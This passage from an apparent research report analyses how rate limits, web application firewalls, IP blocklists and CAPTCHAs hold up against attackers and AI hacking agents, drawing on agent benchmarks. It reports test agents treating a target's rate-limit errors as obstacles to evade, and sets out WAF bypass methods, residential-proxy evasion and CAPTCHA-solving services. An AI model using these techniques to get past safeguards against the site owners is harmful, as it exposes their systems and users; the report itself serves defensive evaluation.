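| Address | 6.9 days | 3.3 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Account | 6.9 days | 6.9 days | 3.3 hours |

*Broken Gates* (2026), a study of how websites detect bots, assumes that attackers can get extra IP addresses by routing traffic through commercial proxies. Extra accounts may be harder to get, particularly if each needs a phone number or a paid contract.

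The formula also depends on how much data one request can fetch. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) used the app's contact lookup to check which of the world's mobile numbers had a WhatsApp account. With one server and five accounts, they checked more than 100 million numbers an hour and found 3.5 billion accounts. WhatsApp did not effectively limit their requests, and it blocked them only once, temporarily, which they attribute to their own error.

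Each query contained 50,000 phone numbers. At 7,000 numbers a second, a session sent only about eight queries a minute, so a cap of 100 queries a minute would not have stopped the scan. To stop it, the service would have had to limit how many phone numbers were checked, rather than how many queries were sent.

By early October 2025, WhatsApp had begun estimating how many different people each account had looked up over its lifetime and capping the total. An attacker can't get around a lifetime cap by waiting. If each account could look up 10,000 people (an invented figure), looking up 1,000,000 people would require 100 accounts.

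### Request volumes in agent tests

Tests of AI agents tend to report commands or steps, which are a poor guide to R because one command can start a scanner that sends thousands of requests. *PentestEval* (2025), for instance, describes a system that allows its agents 10 commands for reconnaissance and 100 for exploitation. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) drew on 11 earlier runs by security-testing agents, which made 399 tool calls in total, or about 36 per run. These numbers don't measure how many requests reached the target.

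The lists that agents use give a rough idea of how much a rate limit can slow an attack. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of AI hacking systems, describes one called Cruiser, whose lists contain 1,806 usernames, 5,393 passwords and 2,695 test inputs for a common type of website flaw. At 100 requests a minute, trying all the test inputs on one form field would take 27 minutes. Trying every password with every username would take 9.7 million requests, or about 68 days, though account lockout would usually stop it much earlier. A rate limit therefore does little against a short list of tests on a known page, but matters much more when the attacker has to search widely or copy a lot of data.

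Running more agents does not necessarily shorten the job. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ARTEMIS, a system that ran up to eight agents at once, on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. If the agents all shared one machine and one account, a per-machine or per-account rate limit would have counted them as one client (m = 1).

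### Choosing better requests

An attacker can also finish sooner by lowering R, and a tenfold cut saves as much time as having ten times as many identities. Gegenhuber's team started with 646 billion possible phone numbers and cut the list to 63 billion, mainly by working out which number ranges Austria and Indonesia use. At 100 million numbers an hour, this shortened the job from about nine months to 26 days.

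People made those choices, but an agent might make similar ones, for example by reading a website's code before searching for hidden pages. Studies so far suggest that searching is one of agents' weaker skills. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) tested five open-source agents on 50 web vulnerabilities. Agents succeeded up to 90% of the time when given accurate information about the vulnerability, but found only about half on their own, mainly because they misread the output of their tools. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar gap between directed tasks and broader searches. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

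According to *AWE* (2026), many AI hacking systems keep no lasting record of the inputs they have tried or of how the target's filters behaved, so they may waste requests by repeating themselves. It is unclear whether an agent needs fewer requests than an ordinary scanner to find the same flaw.

### How agents respond to limit errors

StealthBench tests rate limits directly. Dawson and Wood gave eight models a set of small vulnerable websites, one of which returned errors when an agent sent too many requests. The agents solved that task in 9 of 42 runs. A panel of three language models then judged whether a skilled human tester would have worked so conspicuously, and the panel failed all nine solved runs. The score does not show how carefully the agents behaved in the other 33 runs, because an unsolved run could not count as a stealthy success.

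Another task had the same weakness as WhatsApp. The website limited the number of requests, but one request could contain many attempts. The agents solved the task in only 3 of 44 runs.

Dawson and Wood also examined the reasoning that agents recorded in eight runs, which they chose because the agents had explained themselves before doing something unsafe. Three of these runs involved rate limits. The agents understood the errors but treated the limit as an obstacle to get around. One kept writing that it should be careful, but it meant that it should save its remaining requests for more attempts.

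The test set-up may have encouraged this behaviour. It ended every command after 30 seconds, while some of the limits required a 60-second wait. The task had a solution that needed no waiting, but an agent that missed it would have found it awkward to wait the full 60 seconds. The instructions also did not mention stealth, which a real attacker could ask for.

An agent that ignores rate-limit errors leaves a conspicuous trail without increasing the number of requests accepted. This weakness probably won't last, since ordinary software can keep an agent under a cap. EvoMaster, which automatically tests web interfaces, has a setting that limits requests per minute. According to *Fuzzing REST APIs in Industry* (2026), its developers added the setting for research but found it necessary at Volkswagen, where the test environment copied the flood protection of live systems. Academics who test on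 their own machines don't face this problem, nor do agents on a range without caps.

### Limits set by the model's provider

Papers about AI agents also use "rate limit" for errors from the model provider. An agent sends text to its model before each step, and the provider may refuse the request if the agent has sent too much or the service is busy. This slows the agent down but is not evidence about the target's defences. Error 429 can come from either the provider or the target, so readers need to check which server returned it.

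In StealthBench, the target website's errors were part of the test, but the model providers' rate limits and timeouts made some runs unusable. This is probably why Kimi K3 has only one valid run on the rate-limit task. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 attack runs, cites bug reports about "Overloaded" errors from Anthropic's service. *PentestEval* repeated any model call that failed for such a reason. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware avoids the provider's limits but still faces the target's limits.

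*Mind the Web* (2025) uses "rate limit" to mean a cap on the agent's own actions, which the agent's developer could set to reduce the damage if a malicious web page misleads the agent. This cap protects the agent's user, and an attacker would have no reason to use it.

### Scans and directory queries inside a network

An intruder inside a company network can often scan other machines and query the directory (the database of users and computers) without hitting a rate limit, though there seem to be no published figures on how often. A tight limit on directory queries would be risky because logins and many everyday programs depend on the directory.

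A rate limit on queries might not achieve much. If each answer can contain 1,000 entries, an intruder can list 10,000 accounts with ten queries, which would take six seconds at 100 queries a minute. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) placed an agent inside an Active Directory test network and told it to gather as many accounts as it could. The agent's instructions mention a time limit of about five minutes per command, but that was part of the experimental setup, not a network defence.

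Scanning 1,000 ports (numbered entry points for network services) on each of the university's 8,000 machines would take 8 million probes, or 56 days at a cap of 100 probes a minute. But each machine would receive only 1,000 probes, so the cap has to count them across machines, for example at the firewalls between subnets. Probes that stay within one subnet may not pass through those firewalls, in which case they would not be counted.

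Lin and colleagues worried that large scans could disrupt services in use, and they relied on human observers to prevent this. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could end the session, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. So a range without rate limits may not be much easier to scan from the inside than a real network, unless someone is monitoring the real network.

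### The cost to ordinary users and programs

Caps also slow down legitimate users. If 500 office workers share one internet address and a website allows 100 requests a minute per address, each worker can make only one request every five minutes on average. Counting requests by account avoids this, but only on pages that require a login. Cloudflare lets website owners apply a cap to selected requests, such as failed logins, so that ordinary browsing doesn't count towards it.

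WhatsApp found that a strict cap on queries would disrupt normal conversations, because the app also sends queries about people the user already talks to. WhatsApp therefore counts how many different people an account looks up.

Programs that move data between services are harder to accommodate, because their requests can look just like a data thief's. A customer copying 1,000,000 records into an accounting system would also need 6.9 days at 100 requests a minute. AWS lets operators set limits for individual clients, so they can give a trusted program a higher one. Anyone who steals that program's key gets the higher limit too, and Mandiant's 2025 cases include thieves who used stolen keys to copy data in bulk.

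AI agents that browse on behalf of ordinary people add to the problem. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that websites slow these agents down instead of blocking them. Anonymous agents would get the same limited free access as anonymous human visitors, and logged-in agents would get whatever access their user's subscription allows. The limits would also depend on an agent's stated purpose. An attacker's agent could lie about its purpose, so websites would be safer reserving higher limits for logged-in agents.

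## Web application firewalls

An attacker who knows of a software flaw may need only one request to exploit it, which a rate limit would not stop. A web application firewall (WAF) examines the contents of each request and blocks those that resemble attacks. It usually sits between the internet and the website's server and forwards only the requests it accepts. A company can run its own WAF or rent one from a provider such as Cloudflare.

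### From request to score

A web request has an address, headers with information about the sender's software, cookies, and often a body, which holds the contents of a form or an uploaded file. The WAF first parses the request, splitting it into these parts and finding the individual form fields. It then normalises the text, for instance by decoding special characters and treating capital and small letters alike, so that one rule covers many spellings of the same attack. After that, it checks each part against its rules. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule as an if-then statement. If a certain field contains a certain pattern, the WAF takes an action, such as blocking the request or showing the visitor a CAPTCHA.

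The Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of such rules from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). It works with ModSecurity, an open-source WAF, and compatible programs. Most WAF providers write their own rules, but Akhavani and colleagues say these usually build on the CRS.

A matching CRS rule does not block the request by itself. According to OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, it adds points that depend on the rule's severity:

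score = 5 × critical + 4 × error + 3 × warning + 2 × notice

Each word stands for the number of matching rules of that severity. By default, the WAF blocks any request that scores 5 or more.

Suppose an attacker uses a simple program to enter a database command in a website's search box, hoping the site's database will run it. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language most databases use. The table shows an invented score for the request.

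| Rule that matches | Severity | Points | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request lacks a header that browsers normally send | Notice | 2 | 2 |
| A form field contains a database command | Critical | 5 | 7 |

The request scores 7, so the WAF blocks it. A harmless program that lacks only the header scores 2 and gets through, but if it had three such oddities, it would score 6 and the WAF would block it.

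The CRS also scores the website's response, with a threshold of 4. Blocking the response can keep stolen data from leaving, but it cannot undo a deletion, because the application has already handled the request.

### Missed attacks and blocked customers

Administrators can make the CRS stricter by switching on more rules. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* describes four levels, each of which includes all the rules of the one below.

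| Level | Suitable for | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | Any website | Hardly any |
| 2 | Sites with real customer data, such as an online shop | Some |
| 3 | Online banking | Many |
| 4 | An organisation's most valuable systems | A large number |

Before moving up a level, an administrator has to find the legitimate requests that the new rules would block and write exclusions for them. To find these requests without blocking them, the administrator can run the stricter rules without counting their matches towards the score. An exclusion switches a rule off, either everywhere or only for one page or form field, so the WAF no longer checks for that rule's pattern there. At level 4, finding the requests and writing the exclusions can take many weeks.

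netnea's *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, a tutorial, warns what happens if a company skips this work. The WAF blocks the wrong customer, someone phones a manager, and the company switches the WAF off. The tutorial's author has seen many installations end this way, although he gives no count. He recommends starting with a threshold of about 1,000 and lowering it step by step. Until the threshold comes down, the company has a WAF that blocks almost nothing.

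A high threshold weakens protection most against rarer attacks. More than 50 CRS rules check for SQL injection, so a real attempt can easily score 15 or 20. An unusual attack that only one rule covers scores 5 at most, so any threshold above 5 lets it through. OWASP CRS therefore advises administrators to raise the threshold only temporarily, while they deal with false alarms.

Some providers raise the threshold permanently. Cloudflare offers thresholds of 25, 40 and 60 for its version of the CRS, with 40 as the default. If a critical match is worth five points in Cloudflare's version too, a request would need eight of them to trigger a response at the default. In Cloudflare's *Evaluation example*, a request with a score of 26 triggers a response at a threshold of 25 but not at 40. The OWASP CRS project criticises Cloudflare by name for setting the threshold this high and says that doing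 so will let attacks through. However, Cloudflare also has its own rules, which may block a request that the CRS rules let through.

### Naxsi's allow list

Naxsi, an open-source WAF for the NGINX web server, looks for a few very simple patterns. For example, it treats a web address as suspicious if it contains "<" or the word "drop", which is a database command. A shop that sells drop-leaf tables would need an exception for its product pages.

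The administrator can write these exceptions by hand or let Naxsi generate them in a learning phase, when it logs suspicious requests instead of blocking them. After the learning phase, Naxsi adds points for each match that has no exception and blocks the request when the total reaches a limit. The limit depends on the type of attack. The sample configuration in Naxsi's *Basic Setup* uses 8 for SQL injection and 4 for attempts to reach files outside the website's folder.

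The CRS can stop a new attack only if the attack resembles something its rules describe. Naxsi can stop an attack that nobody has seen before, as long as it contains a character that the site's visitors never send. But every new feature on the website may need new exceptions. If someone attacks the site during the learning phase, the administrator may also approve the attack's pattern by mistake.

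### Requests that look normal

Some attacks contain nothing for either kind of WAF to match. Suppose a customer logs in to a shop, opens order 1001, and then changes the number in the URL to 1002. If the application doesn't check who owns the order, it shows another customer's name and address. Both requests have the same form and contain only ordinary characters, so both score zero, even at level 4. To tell them apart, the WAF would need to have a record of which customer placed each order.

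This flaw is an example of broken access control, the first category in OWASP's list of the ten most serious web risks. Cloudflare notes that the CRS covers parts of the category, such as path traversal, in which the attacker requests files outside the permitted folder. Those requests contain recognisable patterns. Requests that exploit other mistakes in a program's logic usually don't, such as when a customer skips a shop's payment page or uses a discount code twice. A login with a stolen password also looks normal.

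A rate limit may catch someone who tries thousands of order numbers, but not someone who wants one particular order. An AI agent might also find these flaws more easily than an ordinary scanner, because it can read a page and work out what an order number is for.

### SQL injection written by language models

*Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (Karakoc and Yilmaz, 2026) measured how often WAFs stop SQL injection written by language models. Karakoc and Yilmaz used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and compared their systems with older methods. Together the systems generated 240,000 inputs for ten WAFs. Six of the ten were configurations of two open-source WAFs, ModSecurity and Coraza, each run at CRS levels 1 to 3.

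The main system looked up known attacks before writing new ones. Between 0% and 5.7% of its inputs passed ModSecurity and Coraza, depending on the model and the WAF's settings. A rival method got 16.26% of its inputs past ModSecurity at level 1. Cloudflare let through up to 49.5%, perhaps partly because of its higher threshold. Two WAFs that rely on machine learning did worst, letting through up to 92% and 80% of inputs.

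Many of the inputs that got past the firewall would have done no harm. When Karakoc and Yilmaz ran the inputs on a vulnerable test website with a real database, 60% to 64% of those from the main system worked, compared with 21% to 37% for the older methods. The method that got 16.26% past ModSecurity is one of the older ones, so its rate of successful attacks may be much lower.

Even a rate of 5.7% can be enough for an attacker, though, because 57 of 1,000 inputs get through and only one has to work. SQL injection is also one of the attacks the CRS covers best, so a WAF may do worse against rarer ones. All three models are now old, and it is unclear whether newer ones would get more inputs through. For comparison, Karakoc and Yilmaz cite an earlier study in which commercial WAFs stopped 94% of the inputs from sqlmap, a traditional automated SQL injection tool.

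### When the WAF and the website read a request differently

A WAF can have the right rule and still miss an attack if it parses the request differently from the application behind it. For example, the WAF might treat a form field as ending at one point, while the application reads past that point and processes the attack that follows.

Akhavani and colleagues searched for these differences with a program that sent 373,670 altered requests through five WAFs to small test websites. Every request contained a simple attack that the WAFs normally block. The program altered only the text around the attack, such as labels and separators. A request counted as a bypass only if the website could still read the attack. Without this condition, more than half of the altered requests could have counted, because WAFs often let through broken requests that no website can use.

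| Format of the request body | Bypasses |
|---|---|
| JSON, which programs use to exchange data | 557 |
| Multipart, which web forms use for file uploads | 351 |
| XML, another data format | 299 |
| Total | 1,207 |

The total counts each combination of WAF and website software separately. Akhavani and colleagues sort the bypasses into 24 classes. In their abstract, they report bypassing all five WAFs, but their results table lists Amazon's as not bypassed. They ran the tests in 2024 with default settings and reported the bypasses to the companies, which may have fixed many of them since.

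An attacker can use a bypass for one format only if the website accepts that format. To see how often websites do, the researchers tested the password-reset forms on about half of 100 popular websites. More than 90% of the sites that used the standard form format also accepted multipart.

Stricter parsing can close these gaps. The researchers built a program that sits in front of the WAF and corrects or rejects requests that break the published standards. It stopped every multipart, JSON and XML bypass in their paper. Enabling more CRS rules would probably help less, because a WAF cannot apply any rule to text it has misread.

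### The React2Shell emergency

In December 2025, WAF providers had to quickly write rules for a new flaw called React2Shell. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* describes it as a critical flaw that lets attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. It affected React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and related software such as Vercel's Next.js.

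maple3142 and Ginoah, in *Playing Cat and Mouse with WAF*, give a timeline. Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw to Meta, which created React, on 29 November. It became public on 3 December, and working attack code followed within two days. On his website, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, Davidson says that the companies involved had coordinated with WAF providers in advance, which helped protect vulnerable websites from the moment of publication. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* lists new blocking rules for both free and paying customers. It also lists an additional rule for bypasses, which suggests that the first one did not catch every version of the attack.

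Vercel paid people to find such gaps in its own WAF. According to CyberScoop, it offered $50,000 for each verified bypass and paid $1 million for 20 different ones. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) says that 116 researchers took part and that the company updated its WAF 20 times in 48 hours. Two participants, maple3142 and Ginoah, describe ten bypasses. Five exploited parsing differences, the same general weakness that Akhavani and colleagues had studied. The other five exploited React2Shell in a new way that the existing rules did not recognise.

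Vercel's WAF blocked more than 6 million attempts in the following weeks, 2.3 million of them in one 24-hour period. The total is hard to interpret because a few programs may have sent most of the requests, and it excludes any attempts that got through. An emergency rule can protect thousands of websites before their owners install the update, but the 20 bypasses show that skilled people with a strong incentive can find ways past such a rule within days. Vercel's chief executive wrote that many people regard WAFs as a "bandaid", and that a second layer of protection on the servers kept customers safe even if an attacker bypassed the WAF.

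It is unknown how many of the bypasses an AI agent would have found. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Telegram Bots to Track 900+ React2Shell Exploits* describes an attacker who used AI coding tools in a large React2Shell campaign, but it is unclear how many victims had a WAF.

### Servers exposed behind their WAF

A rented WAF protects a website only if all web traffic has to pass through it. The site's domain name points to the WAF provider, which forwards accepted requests to the company's own server, called the origin. If the origin accepts connections from anyone, an attacker who learns its network address can bypass the WAF by connecting directly. The company can prevent this by configuring the origin to accept web traffic only from the provider.

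Akhavani and colleagues mention this kind of bypass but do not measure how common exposed origins are, which matters as much as any detection rate. If, hypothetically, 30% of a provider's customers had exposed origins, even perfect rules would protect at most 70% of customers from an attacker who knew the addresses.

### PACEbench and its rerun

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents against three web application firewalls (WAFs): ModSecurity with the Core Rule Set, Naxsi and Coraza. Each of the three challenges put one WAF in front of a web application with a simple, known vulnerability, and the agent could reach the application only through the WAF. Seven models each had up to five attempts at each challenge, and none solved any.

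The result is weaker evidence that WAFs work than it appears, because the benchmark did not run the same applications without a WAF. Its 17 other single-vulnerability challenges had no WAF, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved seven of them. Three of the seven models tested solved two or fewer. If WAFs made no difference and the protected applications were as hard as the average unprotected one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had a (10/17)³ ≈ 20% chance of failing all three protected challenges. The protected applications were probably easier than average, which would lower this figure, but the paper does not name their vulnerabilities.

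The three WAFs also overlap, since Coraza can run the CRS. The paper describes all three as the latest stable versions, but its Naxsi link leads to the original project. According to the hosting company CubePath, that project ended in 2023 and a separate version has continued since. To save money, the researchers left out some of the developers' strongest AI models.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models in an evaluation that ended on 31 January 2026. The text says that no model solved a WAF challenge, but the table of scores shows Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 solving one of the three.

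| | Published October 2025 | Published February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the results table | 7 | 10 |
| Attempts per challenge | Up to 5 | Up to 5 |
| Best result on the 17 challenges without a WAF | 7 solved | 10 solved |
| Models credited with solving a WAF challenge | None | 3 in the table, none in the text |

The overall scores agree with the table. PACEbench calculates them as a weighted average of four categories, the last of which is the WAF challenges. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this gives

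0.2 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.133 + 0.2 × 0.333 ≈ 0.335

which is the published score. If it had solved no WAF challenge, the score would be about 0.269. The sentence in the text may simply be left over from the first study, whose conclusion it closely resembles.

If the table is right, these three models solved a third of the WAF challenges, compared with 35% to 59% of the single-vulnerability challenges without a WAF. Three challenges are far too few to tell whether the WAFs made a difference. There seem to be no published PACEbench results for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the zero from 2025 does not show the limit of what agents can do now.

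Unlike PACEbench, *CyberPersistBench* (2026) compares agents' results with defences off and on, although it tests machines' built-in security controls rather than WAFs. Agents attempted the same 128 tasks under both conditions, trying to keep their access to machines they had already broken into. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 52 tasks with the controls off and 17 with them on. The same design would work for a WAF, but the result would depend heavily on which flaws the researchers chose. A WAF might stop most SQL injection attempts but have no effect on an agent that changes an order number.

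## IP reputation, bot management and CAPTCHAs

A WAF examines what a request contains. Websites can also try to work out who or what sent it by looking up the network address, examining the visitor's browser and behaviour, or setting a challenge such as a CAPTCHA. Bot-management products combine these checks. They may let through a login attempt from a home connection in a familiar browser, but respond to the same attempt from a rented server with a puzzle or an error.

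### How blocklists are built

Network operators can find hostile addresses by monitoring addresses that nobody uses. Few people have a legitimate reason to contact these, so a computer that tries many of them is almost certainly scanning. *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (Deri and Fusco, 2023) used this method on the networks of an Italian service provider and a northern European university, and counted a remote computer as a scanner if it contacted at least 128 unused addresses in a day.

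Other lists collect reports of attacks or classify addresses by type, such as home connection, rented server or VPN. Cloudflare finds VPN addresses partly by subscribing to VPN services and recording the addresses it receives, as Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users*. A list made this way is incomplete if the addresses keep changing. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) describes a similar attempt to list volunteer-run proxies that help people avoid censorship. The researchers collected more than 13,000 addresses of one type of proxy in 48 days, but turnover prevented a complete list.

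Some IP reputation providers publish blocklists as text files, which a firewall can load to refuse every listed address. Others answer queries about one address at a time. The three query services that Deri and Fusco tried had free limits ranging from 50 lookups a week to 1,000 a day, far too few to check every visitor.

### Missing and outdated entries

The best free list in Deri and Fusco's study, from the Stratosphere project, contained about half of the scanners seen at the service provider but only 15% of those seen at the university. Adding two more lists raised these shares by less than half a percentage point. The lists contained none of the visitors whose traffic had caused no alerts or only minor ones, which suggests that their compilers were cautious about adding addresses.

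*BotScan* (2026) checked three other services against 382 active addresses that botnets (networks of infected devices) contact to receive orders. The results therefore don't directly show how many attacks on login pages a list would stop.

| List or service | Addresses checked | Share listed as suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Stratosphere | Scanners at the service provider | 50.5% |
| Stratosphere | Scanners at the university | 14.6% |
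| AbuseIPDB | 500 scanners at the service provider | 98%, or 25% with full confidence |
| AbuseIPDB | 500 scanners at the university | 68%, or 18% with full confidence |
| VirusTotal | 382 botnet control addresses | 79% |
| URLhaus | 382 botnet control addresses | 70% |
| IBM X-Force | 382 botnet control addresses | 21% |

Based on the AbuseIPDB figures, a company that blocks every reported address would stop far more scanners than one that blocks only those with a full confidence score, but it would probably also turn away more customers.

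Deri and Fusco's lists went out of date slowly. On 17 March, Stratosphere's list from 13 March matched only about 1.4 percentage points fewer scanners than its current list. But *A Decade of Mal-Activity Reporting* (2019) found that 97.7% of reported addresses stopped their malicious activity within two weeks, so a list that keeps entries for months will contain many addresses that are now harmless. Deleting entries quickly avoids this but will miss the few addresses that return.

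### Home connections for rent

A residential proxy passes a customer's traffic through a home internet connection, so the traffic appears to come from the home's IP address. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* (2026) explains that some people knowingly share their connection for money, but others have devices or apps with hidden proxy software. Companies also use these proxies legally, for instance to compare prices or test apps.

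Proxies can be very cheap. SocksEscort, a criminal service that used infected routers, charged $15 a month for 30 proxies and $200 for 5,000, according to The Hacker News' *Authorities Disrupt SocksEscort Proxy Botnet Exploiting 369,000 IPs Across 163 Countries* (2026). If a website allowed 100 requests a minute per address, a million requests would take about a week with a single address, but about three hours with the 60 proxies in two $15 packages. Police and prosecutors shut the service down in March 2026.

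Home IP addresses are difficult to blocklist because they move in and out of use as proxies. IPinfo, which sells data about IP addresses, says that the same address may carry an attack in the afternoon and its owner's video streaming in the evening. *IPinfo Launches Self-Service Residential Proxy Detection API With IPinfo Max*, a company press release published by 01net, describes data on more than 170 million proxy addresses. The average address was visible for 4.56 days, and IPinfo saw 60% of the addresses only once in 90 days.

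*The Invisible Army*, a report by the security firm GreyNoise, covers 4 billion sessions from late November 2025 to late February 2026. It reports that 39% of the addresses were home connections and that 78% of these appeared in only one or two sessions, too briefly for a blocklist to catch them.

The published figures don't fit together, though. GreyNoise counts 5.72 million addresses in total. It says that home connections accounted for 22% of sessions and averaged fewer than three sessions each, but those totals give

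(0.22 × 4.02 billion) / (0.39 × 5.72 million) ≈ 396 sessions per home address.

The low average may come from the sample of 30,000 sessions that GreyNoise used to check its results. In such a small sample, an address could appear once even if it had sent thousands of requests, so the 78% figure would not show that most home addresses disappear. In the same check, GreyNoise found that 38% of the supposed home connections were servers or scanners. IPinfo's figures are better evidence of rapid turnover, although IPinfo sells a tool for detecting these proxies.

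Blocking rented servers may still be worthwhile. GreyNoise found that 1.0% of sessions from hosting companies included an attempt to exploit a flaw, compared with 0.1% of sessions from home connections. GreyNoise suggests that attackers use home connections mainly to look for targets and then attack from servers. If defenders block those servers, attackers can attack from home connections instead.

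### Taking down proxy networks

In January 2026, Google acted against IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks. In one week that month, Google had seen more than 550 threat groups using IPIDEA's addresses for activities that included password spraying. Help Net Security's *Residential proxies make a mockery of IP-based defenses* reports that the network lost about 40% of its capacity. Sessions that GreyNoise linked to IPIDEA fell by 46% between December and February, but GreyNoise says the operators replaced the lost devices within weeks.

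The FBI and several companies acted against another large residential proxy network, NetNut, in July. According to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026), the FBI seized hundreds of domains connected to it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that NetNut had at least 2 million devices and reports that 316 groups of attackers seemed to use it in one week of June.

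Google expects operators to recover partly by buying capacity from competitors, as they did after the IPIDEA action. IPinfo found 46% of proxy addresses in more than one provider's network, so closing one provider can leave many of the same devices available through another. It is unclear whether the takedowns raised prices. Price changes would measure the effect on attackers better than the number of lost devices does.

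### Other people at the same address

Blocking an address can also block innocent users. Many internet providers, especially mobile networks, put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address because addresses are scarce. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026), which used data from a large content delivery network, found that under 2% of active addresses carried over 40% of the traffic.

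Giotsas and Fayed found that the median proportion of automated requests was almost the same for IP addresses that providers share among subscribers (4.8%) as for other addresses (4.7%). Yet Cloudflare's customers rate-limited the shared addresses three times as often. Address sharing is most common in Africa and parts of Asia, so people there are more likely to be slowed down because of somebody else's behaviour.

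A company's own network may also contain proxy software. Sundvall and Brunsdon, of the security firm Infoblox, report that more than 65% of its cloud customers' networks contacted domains linked to residential proxies in 2026. Some of those contacts may have come from employees using a proxy for work. But if a device in the office is carrying other people's traffic, the whole company's IP address may be blocklisted.

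### From puzzles to scores

The next layer examines the browser. Cloudflare uses machine learning to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and website owners can write WAF rules that act on the score. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score from 0.0 (probably a bot) to 1.0 (probably a person) without showing a puzzle. The website decides what to do with a low score, and Google's default threshold is 0.5. Cloudflare's Turnstile also checks the browser in the background and sometimes shows a box for the visitor to tick.

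hCaptcha and the older reCAPTCHA v2 can ask the visitor to solve picture puzzles. In its invisible version, reCAPTCHA v2 checks the visitor silently and shows a puzzle only if the result is inconclusive.

*Broken Gates* searched the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites for four bot-detection products and found at least one on 35,786, or about 10%. The true share is probably higher, because websites often put these checks only on login or sign-up pages. reCAPTCHA v3 accounted for 67% of the detected cases, reCAPTCHA v2 for 25%, Turnstile for 5% and hCaptcha for 3%. These figures count products that were loaded, and a website can load reCAPTCHA v3 but ignore its scores.

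### What solving services can pass

Commercial solving services take the details of a CAPTCHA and return a token, which the customer submits to the website as proof that the challenge was solved. They use human workers, software or both. *Broken Gates* tested seven of these services on login pages the researchers built, with 100 trials for each combination of service and defence. A trial counted as a success only if the company behind the defence accepted the token and, for reCAPTCHA v3, gave a score above 0.5.

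| Defence | Services offering to solve it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| hCaptcha, easy puzzles | 2 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard puzzles | 2 of 7 | 58% for one, 100% for the other |
| reCAPTCHA v2, both versions | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Turnstile, both versions | 6 of 7 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0% to 63%, average 23% |

The paper's main result is a 100% success rate against challenge-based defences, although one service failed 42 of its 100 hard hCaptcha trials. reCAPTCHA v3 was harder because it scores the visit itself. A token that a solving service produces elsewhere probably reflects little of the browsing history that earns a good score.

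CAPTCHA-solving services charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand solved challenges. If an attacker tries ten passwords on each of 10,000 accounts and every attempt triggers a CAPTCHA, solving all 100,000 costs between $10 and $500. Many criminals can afford this, so CAPTCHAs mainly hinder attacks rather than prevent them.

Even reCAPTCHA v3 may only raise the price. The best service against it charges $1.80 to $3.00 per thousand and succeeded 63% of the time. If it also charges for tokens with low scores, a thousand successes would cost

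$1.80 / 0.63 ≈ $2.86 to $3.00 / 0.63 ≈ $4.76.

A website that blocks a visitor after several low scores would make the attack harder still, because the attacker would need a new address or account as well as another token.

### How AI agents fared

The same study tested eight AI agents that can use a browser. Six first tried to log in to the test pages with their normal settings, and each had 20 attempts per page. The cloud versions of Browser-Use and Skyvern often passed hCaptcha and reCAPTCHA v2, which the researchers attribute to those products' built-in CAPTCHA solvers. Manus failed every attempt. No agent solved certain hard hCaptcha puzzles, such as dragging a piece into the right place.

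Perplexity's Comet refused to fill in the login forms because of concerns about bypassing authentication. Its failures reflect its safety policy, and a website cannot rely on such refusals because an attacker can choose a different agent.

NanoBrowser was the only one of the six agents that consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3. It runs as an extension in a person's own Chrome browser, which in the test was signed in to a consumer account. To find out whether the browser explained the result, the researchers ran four other agents in several browser conditions. reCAPTCHA v3 rejected all four unless the browser belonged to an established account with a history of ordinary use; a new account was not enough. With an established account, each agent got in on at least 18 of 20 attempts, and the few failures came from form-filling mistakes.

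The pattern differed somewhat for the other defences. Whether an agent passed Turnstile depended more on how it operated the browser. Two of the four agents failed invisible reCAPTCHA v2 even with the established account, according to the paper's results table, although all four passed according to one passage in the text.

The choice of language model made no difference to reCAPTCHA v3 once the account was in place. Two agents, each running four models, completed between 55% and 99% of their logins, and every completed login scored at least 0.9. Raising the threshold from 0.5 would not have helped much, because it would have blocked many real people before it blocked the agents.

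This makes reCAPTCHA v3 an awkward addition to a cyber range, because the result would depend more on the browser the evaluators supplied than on the model's hacking ability. A highly capable model would fail every time in a fresh test browser, while a much weaker one could pass in a browser with an established account.

### Limits of a test on one's own websites

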